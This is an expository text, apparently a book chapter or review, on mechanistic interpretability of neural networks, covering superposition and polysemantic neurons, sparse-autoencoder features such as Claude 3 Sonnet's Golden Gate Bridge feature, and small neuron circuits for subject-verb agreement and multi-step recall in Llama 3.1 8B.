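The hidden layer of this toy model has no privileged basis, since rotating h and W together leaves WᵀW unchanged. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, and trained a network with ten features and five neurons. When features were on at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. With rarer features, some neurons still represented one feature while others represented several. When features were on 4 per cent of the time or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

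Those neurons are polysemantic, the representation is distributed over them, and the features outnumber the dimensions. Only the last of these is superposition, though people often treat all three as one claim. In the rotated vectors for "keys" and "girl", both neurons varied with both concepts, so they were polysemantic and the code was distributed. But there was no superposition, because there were only two concepts in two dimensions. Their directions were orthogonal, so neither concept interfered with the other. Elhage and colleagues note more generally that every neuron can help represent every input without any superposition.

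The word "distributed" adds to the confusion because it covers two different kinds of code. In an example from neuroscience, a network must represent sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as a red triangle. A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons is distributed because a red triangle activates two of them, but each neuron has one clear meaning. A binary code needs only four neurons and is also distributed, but its individual neurons need not mean anything on their own.

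*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that if a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But such polysemantic neurons can also appear when a layer has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this happens. The random weights at the start of training sometimes favour the same neuron for two features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them together. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would have no feature. Lecomte and colleagues call this mechanism incidental polysemanticity and demonstrated it mainly in simplified settings.

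How to separate the concepts depends on why they share neurons. If a rotation has mixed them, there are no more concepts than neurons, and the right rotation will separate them. If they share neurons by accident, training from a different random start might separate many of them. If they are in superposition, there are more concepts than neurons, so finding them all requires more directions than there are neurons.

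### Reading and removing a superposed feature

Superposition also complicates the tests for whether a unit carries a concept. Two features can be stored in one dimension as opposites, so that h is the first minus the second. A ReLU then recovers the first from h and the second from −h, and errs only when both are on. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe explains only half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher relying on the probe might conclude that the layer represents each feature poorly, even though the next layer could recover both almost perfectly.

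The number of features active at once limits what a layer can hold far more than the total number of features. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear map must read every feature accurately on every sparse input, the layer's width must grow with nearly the square of the number of active features. If the directions are suitably arranged, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of h needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network's next layer cannot carry out such a search, because each neuron computes only one weighted sum and one nonlinearity.

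Ablating one feature can also change the reading of another. In the triangle, suppose that only the second feature is on and an experimenter removes the first feature's direction from h. The second feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.75. The experimenter might wrongly conclude from this drop that the second concept depends on the first.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network has to compute new features from old ones as well as store them, and it is less obvious that it can do so while the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing each absolute value takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. Each neuron handled one feature when the features were common, but every neuron handled many when each feature was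 active in only one in a thousand inputs, and the network still approximated the absolute values usefully.

In networks with less superposition, researchers could trace how features shared a neuron. One neuron might receive feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −0.5, then send its activation to output A with a weight of 0.5 and output B with a weight of 2. When B is −1, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to output B and an unwanted 0.25 to output A. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to output A and an unwanted 4 to output B. Another neuron strongly inhibits output B whenever A is positive, and the ReLU on the output turns the resulting negative number into zero.

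Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, designed a layer that computes, for every pair among d yes-or-no features, whether both are on. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires only when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether both are on. Other features sometimes make the same neurons fire, but rarely when few features are on at once. The required number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log d, which eventually becomes far smaller than the number of pairs. For a million features, though, the eighth power is about 25 billion, so the result shows what is possible in principle but has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

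Adler and Shavit (2024) found that a network needs many more neurons to compute a given number of features than to store them. A layer of width m can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m, provided that few are active at once. But if changing the weights must let one design compute any of a large family of tasks that combine features in pairs, the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as m²/log m. This is because the weights have to encode which task to compute, and a fixed number of layers of width m has only on the order of m² weights. The limit doesn't apply to every individual task, since one with a regular structure may need a much smaller network. Still, it suggests that counting how many directions fit into a layer could greatly overestimate the number of concepts in a network that has to compute most of them itself.

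Training does not always find such solutions. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. This seemed to be computation in superposition, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the design had mixed a linear blend of the features into the task, and that the advantage vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean task and again got a network that handled half of the features. The network handled all of them only when they penalised large errors more heavily, by using the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest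 output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. In this small network, then, a set of about six neurons carries each feature, and activating that set produces the feature.

### Superposition and the size of models

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed that superposition is one reason. If a layer of width m represents most features along evenly spread directions, the squared dot product of two directions averages 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference between features and, they argue, the loss. Shi and colleagues report that simulations of the toy model match this prediction, except when a few features are far more common than the rest. The loss then follows a different power. *Emergent phases of superposition* generalises the theory and derives a lower loss when features differ in frequency, because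 the representation adapts to those differences.

Liu and colleagues also examined open-weight language models and found that the loss fell in inverse proportion to the width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. This is encouragingly close to the theory's prediction of 1, but to obtain it they treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature and measured overlaps only in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. Overlap is unavoidable there because the vocabularies of such models are larger than their width. They did not measure whether concepts such as the plural overlap in the same way in the middle layers.

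### Evidence from trained networks

Elhage and colleagues pointed to several facts about real networks that fit the toy model. The same layer often contains both clear and polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. But these facts were known before the model was built, and later layers may just contain concepts that people find harder to name.

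Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, offer a more independent check. If directions overlap, an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up on one output. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) on small classifiers, in which all 1,000 attacks failed once the layer was wide enough to give each class its own orthogonal direction. In image transformers, the pattern of successful attacks matched the pattern of overlaps more closely when the researchers narrowed the layer. These experiments support a link between overlap and vulnerability, although the overlaps were between output classes rather than concepts inside the network.

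Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in language models more directly. In Pythia, a family of open models, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. In early layers, neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other phrases that shared one of its words. Superposition predicts that neurons which are ambiguous individually can identify a compound together in this way. However, the compound might be a combination of simpler features, each with its own neurons, and the researchers did not try to show that the features outnumbered the neurons.

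Nobody has shown that a large language model has more features than neurons, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the number of features, n, and can compare it with the number of neurons, m, but in a language model n is unknown and depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. This definition would also make one network's features depend on the neurons of another network that nobody has trained.

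Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of candidate directions, but the researcher sets the length of the list in advance. One such list for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, about 12 million of which were ever active. A similar collection for Google's Gemma 2 models was released with a warning that many entries probably overlap, and that 30 million entries would not establish 30 million features. Rotation, chance sharing and redundancy could all contribute to polysemantic neurons, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

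## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: directions found by sparse autoencoders

Even when a layer spreads a concept over many neurons, the concept may lie along one direction, and a single weighted sum of the neurons' activations is then enough to read it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts this way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces the idea to work on word embeddings that began around 2013. In the best-known example from that work, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

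In the weak form of the hypothesis, networks represent some or many of their concepts as directions. In the strong form, they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, regards the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative, because finding many linear representations is poor evidence that a network contains no other kind. Smith also distinguishes both forms from the claim that people can interpret the directions. A network might represent concepts as directions that nobody can interpret, or represent intelligible concepts in a more complicated format.

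A direction for the Golden Gate Bridge can exist even if only the weak form is true, but a list of directions can be a full account of what a layer represents only if the strong form is true.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

With labelled examples, one can find a direction for a known concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge fairly easily, by averaging the activations on texts about the bridge and subtracting the average on other texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without labels. It treats each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace this approach to decades of research on sparse coding.

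Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, which gave them one vector x for each token. The SAE's encoder turns x into an activation for every feature i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads the feature and cᵢ is an offset. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the active features:

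x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the residual stream and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions and offsets to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty. Every active feature adds to it, so the SAE learns to leave most features at zero. The number λ sets the balance between error and penalty. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the sum, the SAE could reduce the penalty without activating fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

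Suppose an SAE's encoder and decoder have both learned the three directions of the toy model's triangle. When only one concept is present, the ReLU removes the interference as before, and the decoder could return x exactly. But the penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate how strongly the concept is present. If λ is 0.2, the loss for an activation f is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is smallest at f = 0.9 rather than 1.

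Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the unexplained part may also contain concepts.

The loss has no term for concepts or for what the rest of the model does with x. The method relies on the hope that the directions that describe the activations briefly are also the ones the network uses. Joshi and colleagues point out that a trained SAE gives one sparse basis with low reconstruction error but doesn't show whether others exist.

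### Finding the bridge and turning it up

Training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To interpret feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most, nearly all of which mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts about similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere activated it more weakly. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activating texts on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and rated those with strong activations as highly consistent with the interpretation.

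The feature also fired on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. The feature therefore responds to more than the English words "Golden Gate".

These tests show that the bridge is usually present when the feature fires strongly, but not that the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring the second, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. They also chose this feature, along with three others, because it was easy to interpret.

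To test the feature's effect on behaviour, the researchers held its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed. Sonnet then wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, when people asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement calls the feature a "specific combination of neurons", which is imprecise because the feature is a direction in the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons.

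Ten times the maximum is far beyond ordinary use, so the demonstration is better evidence of how the direction changes the model's output than of what the feature normally does. Some other experiments had more specific effects. One feature fired on many kinds of mistake in computer code, including misspelt variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers amplified it on correct code, Sonnet made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on code with a bug, Sonnet gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. Amplifying a feature for addition made Sonnet answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explain that the function returns a sum.

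The team also removed features that were active at their natural strength. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". Two features contributed most to the answer "sad": one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some of the most active features mattered much less, including one that responds to "be" in phrases such as "want to be". Directions from an SAE can therefore pass the ablation test as well as the activation test, at least in selected cases.

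### Features against neurons

An SAE would add little if its features only duplicated neurons, so Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons from examples, then checked how well each explanation predicted activations on new text. On average, the explanations predicted activations better for features than for neurons.

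*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared features with neurons in one layer of DINOv3, an image network. The features came from a transcoder trained on a million photographs. A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. For each of 100 features and 100 neurons, an image generator made four pictures that strongly activate the unit. A language model, GPT-5.4, then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the four pictures shared a concept. Features averaged 2.90 and neurons 2.24. The study counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a success, and 74 per cent of the features succeeded, compared with 28 per cent of the neurons.

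"Success" here means only that one language model found a common theme in some generated pictures. Nobody asked people to rate the neurons. In the study's main experiment, four people rated pictures for 100 features, and their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so the success rate would depend heavily on who did the rating. The pilot may also have reused the main experiment's features, for which GPT-5.4's average was also 2.90. The paper describes those features as having high activation, so if the pilot reused them, it compared favourable features with ordinary neurons. The pictures depend on the image generator too, and their quality dropped noticeably when the researchers switched to one trained only on faces. Zhou, Luo and colleagues call the comparison a small pilot.

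Even with these reservations, this result, like the one from Sonnet, suggests that SAE features are easier for an observer to name than neurons are. Neither comparison tested whether the network uses the features more than the neurons. Testing that requires interventions on a particular behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement, where neurons have turned out to be more competitive.

### Splitting and absorption

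In Sonnet, the larger dictionaries added new features and also divided existing ones. The additions included a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. The dictionary with 1 million features has one for San Francisco, which the 4-million dictionary replaces with two more specific features and the 34-million dictionary with eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. If a dictionary lists the concepts that the network itself uses, a larger one should add entries without dividing the old ones.

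Splitting is compatible with features being real. A network could represent both San Francisco and its districts, and a small dictionary would then capture only the coarser level. The split features in Sonnet had directions close to the original one, as this view would predict. Splitting does mean, however, that the number of features an SAE finds for a subject depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

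*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) described a more troublesome kind of splitting. The researchers studied the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known, and compared SAE features in Gemma 2 and other open models with probes trained on labelled words. Some features seemed to detect a given first letter reliably but failed on particular words. For example, one that fired on words beginning with S did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included the information about the letter.

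This arrangement lowers the SAE's loss. Suppose that "starts with S" and "everything else about the word short" are orthogonal directions of length 1, and that the word "short" produces their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single feature along the sum needs one activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Whenever one concept implies another, the SAE can lower its loss by including the general concept's direction in the specific concept's feature. The general feature then fails to activate on some examples of its concept, which can't be seen from its top examples.

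Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE was not enough to fix the problem. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reduced it with Matryoshka SAEs, which contain several nested dictionaries. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so it cannot rely on specific features in the larger ones to represent "starts with S". Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately.

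Absorption is evidence of a flaw in the dictionary the SAE learned, but not evidence against the idea that concepts are directions, because the probes found a direction for each letter. This is therefore one of the few cases where researchers know what the SAE should have found and can see that it found something else.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some only duplicated existing features, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed some information. To test whether features could be divided, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into features for scientists,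 Germany and famous people. In one such experiment on GPT-2, the second SAE explained roughly 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, using an average of about four of its 2,304 features for each direction.

The Einstein feature can still be defended, because the other 45 per cent may include a component specific to Einstein, even though he resembles scientists and Germans. Chimpanzees and gorillas likewise had overlapping but distinct patterns in the network of Hinton and colleagues. Leask and colleagues still saw a use for SAEs. They recommended that researchers choose the size of the dictionary to suit the task, or look for canonical units by other methods.

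Sonnet's largest dictionary is incomplete. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion active features. The model may still represent a concept that has no dedicated feature by combining others. For instance, it could represent New York City by combining features for large cities, places in New York State and cities that aren't capitals.

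The agreement test produced the most damaging result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used to start training. They paired each feature of one SAE with the most similar feature of another. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features had a good match. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

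How much SAEs differ from one another depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty like the one in Sonnet's dictionaries were more consistent than TopK SAEs, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which individual features varied between SAEs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Two SAEs might find the same plane in the activation space but different directions within it, in which case the plane is more plausibly a property of the network than any of the directions.

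### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia transformers with random weights. They measured how interpretable the features were by having a language model write and test explanations of them. The scores were similar to those for trained models. Joshi and colleagues note that features can therefore score highly on automatic explanations even when the underlying structure is random.

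A random network can still give interpretable features because it passes on some of the structure of its input. The same word enters as the same vector each time, and random weights scramble the vector without erasing it, so an SAE can recover a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be simple ones like this, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. The Golden Gate feature is hard to explain this way, because there is no reason to expect random weights to give a Greek sentence, a Japanese sentence and a photograph anything in common, even when all three are about the same bridge. The experiment is therefore a much stronger objection to an average score over thousands of features than to this particular feature.

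*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the complementary test, which uses a trained network but a partly untrained SAE. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder and trained only the other half. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, the language model's predictions were only modestly worse than with a fully trained SAE. When the decoder directions could move only slightly, the SAE closely matched ordinary ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better. In a test that used the five best features to predict a property of the text, the frozen versions trailed by only 3 to 8 per cent.

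If SAEs with frozen parts do nearly as well on these measures as fully trained ones, a good score is weak evidence that a fully trained SAE has found the directions the network uses. Half of each frozen SAE was still trained on the network, however, and a trained encoder may well detect real concepts even if the decoder's directions are arbitrary.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on AxBench, a benchmark that uses two sizes of Gemma 2. AxBench tests how well a method detects a given concept in text and how well it steers the model's answers towards that concept.

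For detection, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Subtracting average activations, as described earlier, scored 0.94, while SAE features scored 0.70. For steering, a language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. It combined these judgments into a score between 0 and 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, adding the difference between the averages scored 0.24, and amplifying an SAE feature scored 0.17.

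Part of the gap in detection came from choosing the wrong features. Wu and colleagues had picked SAE features by their automatic descriptions, whereas the method of averages learned from labelled examples. When they used the same labels to pick the SAE feature, its detection score rose to 0.92, but steering did not improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggested that this was because a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily produce that concept in the output. Once they had filtered out features with little effect on the output, steering with SAEs worked two to three times better and became competitive with methods that learn from labels.

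AxBench is evidence against SAEs as the best way to find a direction for a concept that one can already name. Their remaining advantage is finding concepts that nobody thought to label. The AxBench results are still consistent with the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the difference between two averages is itself a direction.

### Concepts that are nowhere written down

All of these tests assume that there are features to find. Smith questions this assumption for at least some of what a network has learned. In the strong feature hypothesis, as Smith describes it, a feature is a kind of atom, a direction with a specific function in the model. Any mechanism should then break down usefully into these atoms, and one that doesn't would be evidence against the hypothesis. The circle on which some language models represent the days of the week may be such a mechanism, since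 a circle needs two dimensions rather than a single direction.

Smith also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. Dennett described a programmer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program represented "get the queen out early". The tendency came from many rules about other things. Similarly, a language model might behave as if it had a concept, consistently and across many inputs, without any direction whose activation tracks it. An SAE would still return a dictionary, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the concept must be in it.

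A big enough dictionary might contain a feature for any such tendency, but a direction that correlates with early queen moves could summarize what the rules are about to do rather than cause the moves. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases, and by that standard Sonnet explicitly represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has run that test on most of the other features in the dictionary. Smith later wrote that the post should have been more confident, with "is wrong" in its title instead of "could be wrong".

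### If directions were the basis

If concepts are directions, then Sonnet's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is as real as anything else we can measure, amplify and use to predict what the model will write. But its direction combines many coordinates of the residual stream, and other concepts use the same coordinates, so no part of the model is used only for the bridge.

A researcher could monitor the concept with one weighted sum per token. To remove it, she could subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along the bridge's direction, but she would have to repeat this at every token or edit every weight matrix that writes to that direction. Removing it would also weaken concepts whose directions overlap with the bridge's. In Sonnet's dictionary, the nearest features include Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end.

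## Grammatical number in Llama: small sets of neurons

Researchers began looking for directions in language models partly because they had been disappointed by single neurons, although the best-known case started as a success. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. It reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 4,096 numbers, called units. The training data did not label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but one unit learned to separate the two. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers fixed the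 unit at 1 while the network generated text, it wrote mostly favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly unfavourable ones.

Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, but that doesn't follow, because other units may hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the same film reviews fell only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent, and on a second set it rose slightly. On that second set, most classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used only the sentiment neuron. These results show that a classifier can detect sentiment from the other units. Donnelly and Roegiest never removed the unit while the network was generating text, so they didn't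 show whether the network itself could do without it.

Later work moved away from neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, for example, reports that one direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment in a range of models. Superposition gave a theoretical reason to expect individual neurons to mix several concepts, and many researchers stopped using neurons as the parts of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers abandoned neurons too early.

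### The agreement test

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 14,336 MLP neurons in each, or about 459,000 in total. They used four tasks from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues (2025). Each example pairs the beginning of a sentence with a version that needs the other form of the verb:

| Beginning | Verb | Changed beginning | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
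| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each task, the researchers chose neurons with 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. Their measure, m, is the score that the model gives to the right verb form minus the score that it gives to the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. They then computed

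faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the result with all the neurons ablated and m(rest) is the result with only the circuit ablated. Each m is an average over the test examples. Suppose that the full model favours the right verb by 5 points, and by 1 point with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.8 and the rest alone gives 1.2, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95, and completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

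The second score, completeness, detects backup neurons that the circuit leaves out. If two neurons do the same job and the circuit includes only one of them, faithfulness can be perfect, but the rest of the model will also get the verb right, so completeness will be close to 1.

### Before and after the down-projection

An MLP in Llama turns the residual stream's 4,096 numbers into 14,336 neuron activations. The down-projection matrix then compresses these into 4,096 outputs, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the outputs as the "neurons", although the outputs, like the residual stream, lack the privileged basis that the activations have.

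When Arora and colleagues used the activations, they needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this. The activations also outnumber the outputs, and Barez and colleagues link the extra width to more interpretable units. Much of the earlier case against neurons relied on values that were not neurons in the sense used here.

### Finding the neurons with RelP

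Ablating 459,000 neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient. They multiply the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the rate at which m changes with that activation. If the activation differs by 2 and m rises by 0.2 per unit, the estimate is 0.4. This is accurate only if the rate is constant between the two activations, and in a deep network it often isn't. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the rate at several points between them. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes, and still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features.

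They closed the gap with relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues did in *RelP* (2025). The method runs the model normally, then simplifies it before computing the gradient. It holds three things constant for that input: the proportions in which each attention head mixes positions, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor by which the nonlinear function scales its input. The simplified model consists of sums and products, and one backward pass is enough.

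A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. Suppose the two numbers being multiplied are 2 and 3, so the activation is 6. The activation's gradient is 3 with respect to the first number and 2 with respect to the second. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the activation. RelP corrects this by halving the gradients at such products, so that the contributions add up to the activation.

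Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations, on a task in which a model must choose the right name to end a sentence. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. On subject-verb agreement in a much smaller model, RelP was only about as faithful as integrated gradients, but it needed less computation. The evidence that RelP picks better neurons in Llama comes from Arora and colleagues themselves, who scored the final circuits on the original model, so an error in the simplification could not have inflated the results.

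### Two hundred neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron that appears at two token positions is counted twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Circuits of the same size made of SAE features from the same model did no better, even though they could include the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

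The ablation covers only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep working. The 200 neurons produce agreement together with attention, which carries the number of "secretaries" to "cars". The highest-scoring neurons are consistent with this. At "secretaries" and "near", they are mostly in middle layers and respond to the number of the noun. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, they are in the last few layers and respond to the number of the verb.

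Some have a clear meaning. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plurals in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs". Others are mixed. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects such as "they", and positive values, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms that mean "can". (Neurons in Llama can go below zero, so the two signs may have different meanings.)

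The circuit passes the ablation test, but whether it is small depends on whether one counts neurons or connections. A list of 200 neurons is short, but when Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe them.

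### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested a task with a hidden step. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first arrive at Texas and then at Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found such a step in one of Anthropic's Claude models, using transcoders that span several layers. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. With the help of descriptions written by a language model, they picked out 23 of these neurons and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

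The "Texas" group consists of two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21. The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering each of the other groups except "state" also changed the model's top prediction in a way that matched the group's label.

The grouping is weaker evidence than the steering. The researchers already knew the categories from the earlier study when they selected 23 of the 257 neurons, and some of the labels fit their neurons only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The groups also come from a single question.

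In a broader test on all 50 questions in the dataset, the researchers changed the activation of only one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. On most of the questions, they could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that one neuron can have a consistent role in a language model.

### How far the result extends

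The 40 test pairs for each task follow the same sentence pattern as the 300 the researchers used to choose the neurons, so a set that works on "The secretaries near the cars" may not work in other constructions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* by searching for neuron sets in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a task first. They found the highest-scoring neurons on each of ten million ordinary prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting graph into groups of at most 128.

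Two of the groups concern grammatical number. One, of nine neurons, chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". On the prompt "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model gave "are" a probability close to 1, but with these neurons ablated it gave "is" a probability of 0.65. The other group, also of nine neurons, detects the plural ending "-s". Without it, the model continued "some NGOs" with "leaders", as if it had read "some NGO". If this is typical, Llama handles the plural with several sets of neurons that do different jobs, rather than a single set.

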